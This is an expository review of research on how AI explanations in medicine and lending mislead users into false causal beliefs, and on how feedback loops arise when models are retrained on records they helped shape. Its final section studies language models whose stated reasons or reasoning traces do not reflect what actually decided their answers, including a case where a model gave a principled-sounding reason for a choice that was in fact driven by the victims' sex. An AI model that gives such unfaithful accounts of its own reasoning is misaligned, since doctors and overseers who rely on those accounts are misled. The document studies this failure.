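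Real models do give medications high scores. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. For one patient, with a predicted probability of about 93%, the six features that raised the risk most were all drugs from the last stay, including several for cancer and one for the nausea that chemotherapy causes. Together they add about 1.5 to the log odds, which multiplies the predicted odds of readmission by more than four. Caruana and colleagues took this as a sign that the patient's cancer was responding poorly to treatment. They stress that the model is not causal and that experts have to work out the reasons behind the patterns it finds. Taking away the nausea drug would lower the predicted risk but would not treat the cancer.

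The pneumonia model also predicts lower risk for patients who were not tested for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, so a hospital could lower its patients' predicted risk by cancelling the test. The pattern probably arises because doctors don't order the test for people who look well.

Treating a symptom fails for the same reason as lowering blood pressure did in the earlier example. A drug that lowers a sepsis patient's fever may also lower the predicted risk, but the infection remains. Even treating a true cause does not always help. Asbestos causes a cancer of the lining of the lungs, usually decades after exposure, and removing it from a patient's home after the diagnosis will not shrink the tumour.

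Loan advice can fail in the same way. Bauer and colleagues imagine a bank whose model relies on how applicants charge their smartphones. Charging habits might be a sign that someone is organised and pays bills on time. An applicant who learns about this can start charging the phone every night and perhaps get the loan, but will be no better able to repay it. The advice may be good for the applicant, but it can lead the bank to approve loans that are riskier than they look.

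Sometimes changing a feature that an AI's explanation highlights does change the outcome. In their study of laypeople, Jin and colleagues mention a house seller who uses an explanation to raise the value of the property. If the explanation gives a balcony a high score, adding one may well raise the price. But the seller knows this from experience of what buyers like, and the score adds little evidence that balconies cause higher prices.

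### Do people draw these conclusions?

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022), Tešić and Hahn tested whether people infer from a factor's role in an AI's prediction that changing the factor will change the outcome. They asked 93 people in Britain and Ireland to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third also received an explanation for each of nine factors, such as that the AI would have predicted £30,000 or more "If Tom had owned an office plant". Participants then rated from 0 to 100 whether people with an office plant earn more, and whether Tom should get one in the hope of earning more.

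People who saw the explanations were more willing to recommend the changes, but they did not think the factors predicted salary any better than people who saw only the AI's prediction did. For two factors that plausibly do affect salary, an advanced degree and the sector Tom works in, the explanations made no significant difference, perhaps because people already recommended them strongly.

A second experiment with 271 people gave the same main result. Half of them also read a note that AI systems learn correlations, which may not be causal. Among those who read the note, people who saw the explanations were no more willing to recommend the changes than people who saw only the prediction. The effect was small in the first experiment, and ratings for the office plant stayed low overall. Recommendations are also an indirect measure of causal beliefs, since some participants may have been going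 along with the AI. These explanations described a change that would flip the AI's prediction, which suggests an action more strongly than a list of importance scores does.

In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) studied what people retain once they no longer have an AI's help. They asked 160 Americans to sort photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Everyone read a description of the styles, then classified six buildings without AI, twelve in one of four conditions, and six more without AI. The AI's answers were always correct, but in one condition its explanations didn't fit them. For instance, it described an Art Nouveau building by features typical of Art Deco. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions.

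| Help with the twelve buildings | Correct on those twelve | Correct afterwards, without AI | Grade for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |
| Answer and right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations have a "misinformation effect" that lasts after people stop using the AI. The results support this only weakly. In the final test, people who had seen wrong explanations scored nine points lower than people who had seen right ones, or about half a building out of six. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). They scored only two points lower than people who had seen the answers alone, and twelve points higher than people who had had no help. So the wrong explanations may mostly have failed to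 help people learn, rather than misled them, while people still learned something from the correct answers.

The descriptions are better evidence of false beliefs. People who had seen wrong explanations described the styles significantly less well than people who had seen only the answers, which suggests that they had picked up some of the wrong features. But they did not do significantly worse than people who had no help. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the explanations as sentences, which may teach more directly than a heatmap or a list of scores.

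In Bauer and colleagues' first study of feature attributions, 607 laypeople decided whether to lend money to strangers after seeing ten facts about each, including how competitive, patient and agreeable the person was. Everyone made ten decisions alone, twenty with an AI's predictions, and then ten more alone. Half the participants also saw LIME scores with the predictions. No one found out during the study whether a borrower had repaid.

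The scores changed how people judged borrowers even after the AI was removed. People who had seen the scores gave competitiveness about 2.5 times as much weight as before, and patience about 1.6 times as much, relative to the group that saw only predictions. Both changes matched the scores. People had relied most on agreeableness at the start, and LIME showed that it had little effect on the model's predictions. They relied on it less while they could see the scores, but went back to their old habit afterwards.

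This learning made their decisions worse. Both groups were right about 60% of the time at first. Afterwards, people who had seen the scores were right 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had seen only predictions. The decline came mainly from decisions about very competitive borrowers. People already suspected that such borrowers wouldn't repay, and the scores strengthened that suspicion too much, so they turned down many who would have repaid. The explanations misled people even though no one had tampered with them, because people applied one feature's score without considering the other nine features that the model had weighed alongside it.

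### Does expert knowledge protect people?

Doctors may be less likely to draw such false conclusions, because they know far more about disease than laypeople know about architecture or strangers' finances. A cardiologist will not conclude from a heatmap that the corner of an X-ray causes heart failure. The asthma case only partly supports this argument, because the doctors' knowledge explained the pattern but the researchers questioned the rule first.

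Bauer and colleagues' second study is the only one of these experiments to use experts, though they worked in real estate. The 153 participants estimated asking prices per square metre for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. They also said how much the city, a balcony and the share of Green voters in the district each added to the price. Some then saw an AI's predictions, some saw the predictions with SHAP scores, and some had no help. Afterwards, they all said again how much they thought each feature added.

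Predictions alone changed nothing. The experts' beliefs moved by an average of €165 with predictions and €166 without any AI. With SHAP scores they moved by €299. Bauer and colleagues treat the new belief as a mixture of the old one and the explanation:

$$\text{new belief}=a\times\text{old belief}+(1-a)\times\text{SHAP score}$$

By their estimate, experts who saw the scores gave about a quarter of the weight to the explanation and the rest to their old belief. With $a=0.75$, an expert who thought a balcony added €1,000 and then saw a score of €200 would revise the estimate to €800.

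The experts did resist some explanations, but their resistance depended on whether they agreed with them. When they were confident in their original view, a score influenced their belief about three times as strongly if it had the same sign as that view. When they were unsure, agreement made no significant difference. Knowledge can therefore protect experts from a false score that contradicts a true belief, but experts who are confident in a false belief may resist a true score and offer little resistance to a false one that supports it. Doctors may be most vulnerable to false scores in the areas of medicine where the least is known, which are also the areas where researchers hope to learn something from AI.

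At the end, each expert priced a flat in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market. They also applied what they had learned to this flat, although it may not hold there.

| Average estimate for Chemnitz | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions only | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and SHAP scores | €3,140 | €6,092 |

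Experts who had seen the scores priced flats in the greener district almost €3,000 higher, although the scores for Frankfurt and Cologne had implied a gap of under €1,300. The experts had clearly treated a description of a model for two cities as a fact about housing in general. The exact figures are unreliable because each group had so few experts, and the scores made no significant difference to the accuracy of the Chemnitz estimates.

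None of these experiments involved clinicians or asked people what causes a disease. But medical researchers have drawn causal conclusions from AI explanations in published papers. In the appendicitis study mentioned earlier, researchers concluded from SHAP scores that good nutrition and immune status protect patients from septic shock. That may be true, since poor nutrition weakens the body's defences. But severe infection also lowers some of the blood values that doctors use to judge nutrition, so the scores would look much the same if the infection had caused the low values.

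## How acting on an explanation can reinforce a false belief

A doctor who thinks a drug works only for some patients will give it mostly to those patients, and so will see it work mostly in them. Reinforcement happens when a person becomes more confident in a belief because of evidence that the belief helped to produce.

AI explanations could start such a loop in several ways. Doctors may treat patients according to the false belief and then learn from those patients. Hospitals may retrain the model on the same patients' records. Users may "correct" an explanation that looks wrong to them, and developers may build the correction into the model.

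Haufe and colleagues warn of a "circular reinforcement of wrong beliefs" that could harm science as well as patients. In their example, a model uses a suppressor to remove noise for every patient, so the explanation keeps highlighting the suppressor, and a reader may conclude from repetition alone that it carries essential information about the disease. A doctor who has seen age near the top of the list on 200 screens may feel that 200 patients support the belief, although all the screens come from one model and together are little more than a single observation about how that model works. Haufe and colleagues argue this without data from clinics.

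### Learning from one's own patients

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned at once whether the patient recovered. The labels were false, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

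The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. At the end, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. Vinas and colleagues count 50 as the correct answer for both, because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points. A physician might reasonably have answered 70, the recovery rate with the drug, but the two ratings should still have been the same.

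Following the labels makes them look true. If a physician treats a share $t$ of a group, the share of the group that should recover is

$$0.70\,t+0.20\,(1-t)=0.20+0.50\,t$$

At the physicians' treatment rates, this means that about 65% of the "high" patients recover, or 19 out of 30, compared with 48% of the "low" patients, or 14 out of 30. The physicians created this difference by treating the two groups differently, but they would also expect to see it if the labels were right.

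| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" |
|---|---|---|
| Share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Recovery among all patients | 65% | 48% |
| Recovery among treated patients | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery among untreated patients | 20% | 20% |

To discover the error, a physician has to compare the "high" and "low" groups separately among treated and untreated patients, as in the last two rows. This is difficult because the average physician left only about three of the 30 "high" patients untreated, and there is an even chance that none of those three recovers. A physician who followed the labels completely couldn't make the comparison, and would see 70% of the "high" group and 20% of the "low" group recover, which would be good reason to think the labels were excellent.

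### When the treatment does nothing

The gap in recovery can't fully explain the physicians' mistake, because other physicians made it when there was no gap. In a second experiment, with 118 new physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the two groups recovered equally often. The physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct answer was zero. The difference of about 20 points was slightly larger than in the first experiment.

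A causal illusion is the belief that one thing causes another when it doesn't. People are most prone to it when many patients take a useless treatment and many recover anyway, because treatment and recovery then often occur together. In the second experiment, physicians followed the labels and gave the drug more often to "high" patients, whom they expected it to help. At those treatment rates, a physician would see about 16 "high" patients take the drug and recover, but only about eight "low" ones, even though these patients would have recovered just as often without it.

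Seeing more patients does not seem to cure the illusion. For *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019) showed 150 psychology students the records of patients who had or hadn't taken a useless drug. Out of every 48 patients, 36 took the drug and 27 of these recovered, while 12 took nothing and nine of these recovered. The effect of the drug is the difference between the two recovery rates:

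$$\Delta P=\frac{27}{36}-\frac{9}{12}=0.75-0.75=0$$

Students who saw 288 patients rated the drug's effectiveness at 55 out of 100 on average, no lower than the rating from students who saw only 48. They estimated that 72 of 100 new patients would recover with the drug, which is close to the truth, but that only 58 would recover without it. Another group had to rate the drug and estimate both recovery rates after every 48 patients. Their final rating was lower, at 44, so asking about untreated patients helped a little.

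People judge a treatment's effect more accurately when someone arranges the comparison for them. Blanco, Moreno-Fernández and Matute (2020), in *When Success Is Not Enough*, showed 99 people a headache diary covering 20 days before a treatment and 20 days on it. The treatment cut the share of days with a headache by 30 percentage points, either from 40% to 10% or from 70% to 40%. People's estimates of the cut were about the same in both cases, but they thought the treatment was more effective in the first. This may not have been a mistake, since the treatment removed three-quarters of the headaches in the first case and less than half in the second.

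### What the physicians' ratings can show

The two experiments with physicians are good evidence that doctors can keep believing a false AI label despite their experience with their own patients. They are weaker evidence of reinforcement, because the physicians rated the drug only once, at the end. The label may have convinced them at the start and experience failed to change their minds, or experience may have made them surer. Physicians who treated more of the "low" patients also rated the drug as more effective for them. That fits reinforcement, but it may only mean that physicians with more faith in the drug used it more.

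Deferring to the label may also have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results can't fully separate bias from reasonable deference, though they think the recovery rates should at least have changed the ratings. It's also unclear how much attributing the labels to an AI mattered. The physicians' attitudes to AI made no significant difference to how they treated patients, and the researchers had earlier found the same pattern in lay people given labels that weren't attributed to an AI.

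More importantly for AI explanations, the study used labels rather than feature attributions. A label such as "highly sensitive" is a direct claim about a patient, but a doctor has to misread an attribution to take it as a claim about the disease. A doctor could make that mistake in the blood-pressure case described earlier, where the disease is equally common at all ages but the explanation can make old age look protective. Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients come to a clinic, and 100 in each group have the disease. A doctor who believes old age is protective orders a definitive test for 80% of the younger patients and 40% of the older ones, choosing at random within each group. The tests find 80 cases among the younger patients and 40 among the older ones.

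The clinic's figures now show half as much disease in older people, just as the doctor expected. If the doctor tested patients at random, 10% of tests would be positive in both age groups, showing that the disease is equally common in both. But doctors choose whom to test. If this one tests older patients only when they look very ill, a higher share of their tests will be positive, and the comparison becomes hard to interpret.

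### Errors that outlast the AI

A false belief might fade once a doctor stops using the AI that caused it. In Vicente and Matute's (2023) *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people went on making an AI's mistakes after it was gone. They sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. The AI's advice was usually right, but it was always wrong about one type of sample, in which the majority was a modest 60 to 40. The rule was simple and everyone had practised it, so people working alone rarely made mistakes. The error rates for this type of sample in two of the experiments were:

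| Group | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| No AI in either part | 6% | 5% |
| AI, then no AI (repeat experiment) | 37% | 33% |
| No AI, then AI (repeat experiment) | 7% | 37% |

In the first of these experiments, about half of the effect disappeared once the AI was removed, while in the repeat experiment nearly all of it remained. The last row is perhaps the most worrying, because these people had already done the task alone with few errors, and that experience didn't protect them when they later got the AI's advice. About 81% of participants in the repeat experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes.

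The AI also influenced how people classified samples it had never advised on. Five of these samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so there was no right answer. People who had already used the AI classified an average of 3.7 of the five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 for people who had not used it yet.

The participants were students and lay people, the second part came straight after the first, and the AI gave answers without explanations, so the results don't show what happens to a doctor over a year. The study in which people learned to recognise architectural styles provides a little evidence that wrong explanations also have a lasting effect. If doctors do keep repeating an AI's errors after they stop using it, their later opinions will agree with the AI partly because it influenced them, and anyone who treats those opinions as independent support for the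 AI will count the same error twice.

### From people to the AI and back

Glickman and Sharot (2024) found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that a neural network amplified a bias in the human answers it was trained on. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

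The network made the bias bigger because people's answers were inconsistent. If answers are random but 53% are "sad" and 47% are "happy", a model will be right most often by always choosing "sad", which turns a bias of three percentage points above an even split into one of 50. Glickman and Sharot's network did this when they trained it on random answers with this bias, but its bias stayed at three points when they trained it on accurate answers with the same bias. Doctors often disagree about what a scan shows, so a network trained on their opinions could exaggerate a bias in the same way, although the experiment did not test this.

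Next, new participants worked with the biased network. For each set of faces, they answered first, then saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers became more biased over time. They chose "more sad" about 50% of the time before working with the network, 51% in the first block of trials with it and 61% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

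Nobody trained a second network on the new group's answers, so the experiment shows bias passing from people to an AI and back to people once, but not whether it would keep growing. The participants also were not told the correct answers for the faces, whereas a doctor often finds out later what was wrong with a patient.

The same process can improve people's judgement when the AI is right. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their estimates were off by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 15.0 before. But a model can give right answers with wrong attributions, so a doctor who learns to trust its answers may also come to believe its false explanations.

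### Predictions that change the records

Hospitals retrain models because patients, treatments and definitions of disease change. But once doctors act on a model, its predictions also affect the new records used for retraining.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer, because of the side effects. It decides to treat only those likely to survive for six months, and builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour was growing. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so the hospital stops treating patients who have them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the wrong patients.

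The example has no numbers, but these would fit it:

| Six-month survival | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| With radiotherapy | 60% | 40% |
| Without radiotherapy | 60% | 20% |
| Old policy (treat everyone) | 60% | 40% |
| New policy (treat if predicted survival is above 50%) | 60% | 20% |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths for every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, yet the model now looks better. If the two kinds of tumour are equally common, its area under the curve rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the patients predicted to do badly now do even worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the area under the curve can't fall in such a case, however accurate the model was at first, as long as the hospital used to treat everyone and the treatment never harms survival. Their proof covers only a single yes-or-no feature, but doctors do use predictions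 in this way. For example, some scores for small cell lung cancer are meant partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile.

Retraining the model would then make its explanations reflect the harm. With only one feature, a SHAP score is the prediction minus the average prediction. Under the old policy, a fast-growing tumour gets a score of 40 − 50 = −10 points. A model retrained on records from the new policy gives it 20 − 40 = −20. A doctor who had concluded from the first score that these patients were beyond help would see twice as much support for that belief, but the score changed because the hospital stopped treating them. Both scores describe the model correctly, and the association with survival is real, but the doctor is wrong about the effect of treatment.

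Checking the model's calibration, which means comparing predicted with actual rates, would reveal the change before retraining. The original model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20% did. A useful model also fails this check, because doctors who use it prevent some of the deaths it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes, and so is useless for decisions about treatment. A hospital that sees poor calibration therefore has to find out whether patients are doing better or worse. If it simply retrains the model, the predictions will match the records again and the check will no longer show the change.

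### False alarms that come true

The radiotherapy model was right about survival under the old policy, but a model's wrong predictions can also come to look correct. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, consider a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If it wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may switch to palliative care, which relieves suffering without treating the illness. The patient may then die because of the switch, and the hospital's records will show a correct prediction.

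Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 100 will die regardless of treatment and 900 will survive if treated. The model flags 80 of the first group and 180 of the second as likely to die. If doctors ignore the warnings and treat everyone, 80 of the 260 flagged patients die, so about 31% of the warnings are correct. If doctors instead give every flagged patient only palliative care and all of them die, 100% of the warnings appear correct, and the next model is trained on data with 280 deaths instead of 100.

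Adam and colleagues simulated this with the records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at an American hospital. Whenever the model raised a false alarm and the simulated doctor trusted it, they changed the outcome to "died". They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. With full trust, the false alarm rate kept rising from 20% as the model predicted death more often. The area under the curve stayed much the same, because the model still ranked patients in almost the same order. The researchers could detect the rise because they had kept some records unaltered, but a hospital in this position would have no such records for its new patients.

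When the simulated doctors were more sceptical, false alarms rose much less. Full trust is an extreme assumption, as doctors don't withdraw treatment because of a single number, and some patients would survive without it. The simulation shows that the loop is possible and which figures would fail to reveal it, but not how strong the loop is in a real hospital.

Testing a model before doctors use it won't reveal the problem. Hospitals often run a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions for real patients but nobody on the ward sees the predictions. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that these unseen predictions can't change treatment, so the loop never starts.

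### When good care hides a risk

Retraining can also make a real danger look harmless. Suppose half the patients with very fast breathing would develop septic shock, but the model's alert leads doctors to give antibiotics early and only a fifth develop it. A model retrained on these records will assign fast breathing a 20% risk. If that is also the ward's average risk, the feature's score falls to about zero. This resembles the pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective, except that here the AI prompted the care that hides the danger.

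This loop is less stable than the one with palliative care. If doctors conclude that fast breathing doesn't matter and stop treating it early, half of these patients will again develop shock. Those cases will appear in the next set of records and eventually correct the false belief, but only after patients have been harmed.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues analyse the general problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. A new risk score will give the wrong risks if it replaces one that already guides treatment, because it was trained on patients whom the old score had helped to protect. The problem can also spread to models for other outcomes. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* gives the example of a sepsis model that saves lives and so changes the records developers might later use to build a model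 that predicts death.

One simple remedy is to judge a model only on patients who received no preventive treatment, since the prediction hasn't altered their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) discuss this approach in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*. But untreated patients are not typical, because doctors had a reason not to treat them, often that they looked well.

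### Corrections that make the model worse

People who see an explanation they think is wrong often want to fix the model. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies of how people do this with models that work with text. Typically, people mark the words in an explanation that shouldn't matter, and developers remove those words from the training data or change the model directly. The process can then start again with a new explanation.

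Acting on an explanation sometimes improves a model. In their 2016 LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues had people recruited online remove irrelevant words from a text classifier over three rounds. The classifier did better on new text after each round because the removed words were shortcuts.

Removing a suppressor has the opposite effect, as the two-feature example showed when the error rate rose from 3% to 13%. In the blood-pressure case, an expert might notice that the model gives age a large score, know that the disease is equally common at all ages, and ask the developers to take age out. The expert is right about the disease and wrong about what the model needs. Suppose the disease raises blood pressure by 15 points:

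| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| 40-year-old | 120 | 135 |
| 80-year-old | 140 | 155 |

The model can use age to work out each patient's normal blood pressure and make no mistakes. Without age, no single cut-off separates sick patients from healthy ones, because a healthy 80-year-old has a higher reading than a sick 40-year-old. A cut-off of 130 finds every sick patient but also flags every healthy 80-year-old, and a cut-off of 145 misses every sick 40-year-old.

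The correction can also create a new false belief. If the developers choose the lower cut-off and nobody checks the diagnoses, the hospital's records will list every 80-year-old as having the disease. Age, which had nothing to do with the disease, will then be strongly associated with it in the data. A model trained on these records would give age a high score, and this time the score would pass any test based on association.

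Meanwhile, the expert may feel confirmed because the new explanation includes only blood pressure, which makes medical sense. But the expert removed everything that didn't make sense. Similarly, the network that researchers retrained to move its heatmaps into radiologists' outlines became no more accurate. When people edit an explanation to fit their beliefs, its agreement with those beliefs is not evidence for them.

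Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report patterns that make such mistakes more likely. People tend to correct the few features that differ most from what they expected and ignore the rest. A suppressor is a likely target because it has no visible connection to the outcome. A fix that improves the answer for one patient can also contribute to worse performance overall. Some users expect a model to improve after a session with it, even if they gave it no feedback.

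An accuracy test on the hospital's own patients would not show whether the expert was right to remove a feature. Removing age from the blood-pressure model makes it less accurate, but so does removing a genuine shortcut, such as a drainage tube, as long as the shortcut still works at that hospital. Developers would need to test the model with and without the feature on patients for whom the shortcut fails, such as people with a collapsed lung and no tube yet. If removing the feature makes the model more accurate for those patients, the correction was probably sound.

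### When outcomes, colleagues and trials correct the error

None of these studies tracked whether a wrong attribution changed a clinician's beliefs and then affected that clinician's later patients. The experiments with people used labels or bare answers, and the work on retraining consists of proofs and simulations. The loops might not persist in a real hospital, where doctors see how their patients do, discuss cases with colleagues and read the results of trials.

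Patient outcomes correct a doctor's false belief if the doctor learns the outcome for every patient and the doctor's own decisions didn't cause those outcomes. Suppose a doctor sends a patient home because age seems to protect against the disease. If the disease is severe and progresses quickly, the patient will probably return within days and the mistake will be hard to miss, although another doctor may see it instead. If the disease progresses slowly, or the patient goes to a different hospital, the first doctor may never find out. In the palliative-care example, following up every patient wouldn't help, because the treatment decision produced the outcome that seems to justify it.

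Colleagues can help if they formed their opinions independently of the AI. Two doctors who have used the same software for a year may share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. People may also give a colleague's view less weight than an AI's. Glickman and Sharot's participants changed their answers about the faces 33% of the time when they disagreed with the AI, but only 11% of the time when they disagreed with another person. Much of this difference came from the label alone, since participants who saw other people's answers but thought they came from an AI changed their own 32% of the time. These were lay people judging faces, and a junior doctor who disagrees with a senior one might well behave differently.

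A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so physicians' beliefs don't affect who receives it. If a coin toss had determined which of the physicians' 60 patients got the drug, about half of each group would have received it, and about 45% of each group would have recovered. The similar recovery rates would have shown that the labels were useless, and comparing treated with untreated patients would have shown the drug's true effect. In the radiotherapy example, a trial comparing survival under the two policies would have shown that the new one was worse, even though the model's accuracy suggested it was better.

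Hospitals sometimes run trials of AI systems, but a trial of a whole system may find that it helps patients on average even if its explanations have taught doctors something false. The trial would reveal the false belief only if someone thought to test for it, and a doctor who has gradually come to feel that older patients are at lower risk may never have put that belief into words.

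## Written explanations from language models

A language model can state a medical claim in words, whereas a doctor has to supply one to draw a false conclusion from a heatmap. Asked why it diagnosed a heart attack, a model might write that "ST-segment elevation indicates myocardial ischemia", meaning that a raised stretch of the heart trace shows that the heart muscle is short of blood. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) give this example in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* and point out that the sentence sounds just as authoritative if the patient has pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart that can look similar on the trace.

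SHAP and Grad-CAM are calculations that someone runs on a model, whereas a language model's stated reason for a diagnosis is more output from the model itself. The model generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on the text so far. Nothing in this process checks the stated reason against the computation that produced the diagnosis.

Some reasons are post-hoc, meaning the model generates them after the answer to justify it. Others come from a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many newer models generate before they answer. The answer depends partly on the trace, so a trace is a better candidate for an explanation than a post-hoc reason, but it may still leave out whatever decided the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) adds that users often see only a summary by a smaller model or a label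 such as "analysing" instead of the trace.

### True of the model, true of the patient

Suppose a language model diagnoses heart disease in every man over 60 and ignores the rest of the record. It receives the record of a 65-year-old whose heart trace has a flat ST segment during exercise, which can be a sign of heart disease. It might give any of these reasons:

| Stated reason | True of the model? | True of the world? |
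|---|---|---|
| "He is 65, and all men over 60 have heart disease" | Yes | No |
| "His ST segment is flat, which can be a sign of heart disease" | No | Yes |
| "His cholesterol is normal, which is a sign of heart disease" | No | No |

A doctor can check the last column against medical knowledge, and would reject the first and third reasons but accept the second, although it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The second reason would also meet the statistical association property, since a flat ST segment does go with heart disease. With suppressors, the danger was that a doctor would take a faithful score for a fact about the disease. In this case the doctor wrongly believes that the model based its diagnosis on the flat ST segment, and may then trust its diagnosis of the next man over 60, whose heart is healthy.

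### Do stated reasons describe the model?

Editing the record would expose this model. If someone changes the man's age to 50, the diagnosis flips, and if someone changes the ST segment, it doesn't. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea. They gave 18 language models short descriptions of cases from seven datasets, including heart disease, diabetes and the recurrence of breast cancer, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Other AI models then predicted how the first model would answer a similar case that differed in one or two features. They predicted once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

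$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

The gain from an explanation is the increase in accuracy divided by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 70% to 80% is a gain of 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Explanations from all 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, improved the predictors' accuracy, with average gains from 11% to 37%. The conclusion was the same when the predictors saw reasoning traces instead of explanations.

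But in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing "the principle of not taking active measures". When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Among the breast cancer cases, explanations were almost twice as likely to mislead when only one of the two patients had received radiotherapy.

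Self-knowledge also accounts for at most a small part of the average gain. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, about nine-tenths of the gain remained. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The difference is consistent enough to suggest that models have some special access to their own workings, but most of what helped the predictors was an account of the case that another capable model could have written.

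Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and users should stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers. They support this with arguments rather than an experiment, and Mayne and colleagues' results count against discarding stated reasons altogether. An auditor who reads thousands of explanations can learn something about how a model behaves, but a doctor with one patient and one explanation can't tell whether that explanation is misleading. Mayne and colleagues themselves say that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical.

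### Fluency as a sign of accuracy

A colleague who is unsure of a diagnosis tends to hesitate or hedge, so it makes sense to take a fluent explanation from a person as a sign of knowledge. Khanna and colleagues argue that readers apply the same habit to language models, which write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. Their formula gives the reader's belief in the option that the AI recommends:

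$$\pi=\frac{p\,\mu\,e^{\lambda q}}{p\,\mu\,e^{\lambda q}+(1-p)\,\dfrac{1-\mu}{n-1}}$$

Here $p$ is the reader's belief before the advice, $\mu$ is how often the AI is right, and $n$ is the number of options. The explanation's perceived quality is $q$, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is how strongly that quality sways the reader. If $\lambda$ is zero, the term $e^{\lambda q}$ equals 1 and the formula is Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a belief on new evidence.

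Suppose a doctor is choosing among five drugs and gives drug A a 60% chance of being right, drug B 30%, and the other three 10% between them. An AI that is right 73% of the time recommends B. Without an explanation, the doctor's belief in B should rise to

$$\frac{0.30\times0.73}{0.30\times0.73+0.70\times0.0675}\approx0.82$$

Now add a well-written explanation, with $q=0.7$ and $\lambda=1$, so that $e^{\lambda q}$ is about 2:

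$$\frac{0.30\times0.73\times2.01}{0.30\times0.73\times2.01+0.70\times0.0675}\approx0.90$$

The doctor has responded as if the AI were right 84% of the time. This does no harm if B is the right drug, but if A is right, the doctor's confidence in it has dropped from 60% to 8%. The recommendation without an explanation would have lowered it to 15%.

Khanna and colleagues tested the account on 257 medical students in China. Each student answered 15 questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, dividing 100 percentage points among the drugs before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Half the students also saw GPT-4o's reasons. When the advice was right, the reasons raised the average probability students gave the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7%. When the advice was wrong, the reasons lowered that probability from 14.3% to 9.4%. The advice was right 73% of the time, so the reasons raised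 the average probability by about three points overall.

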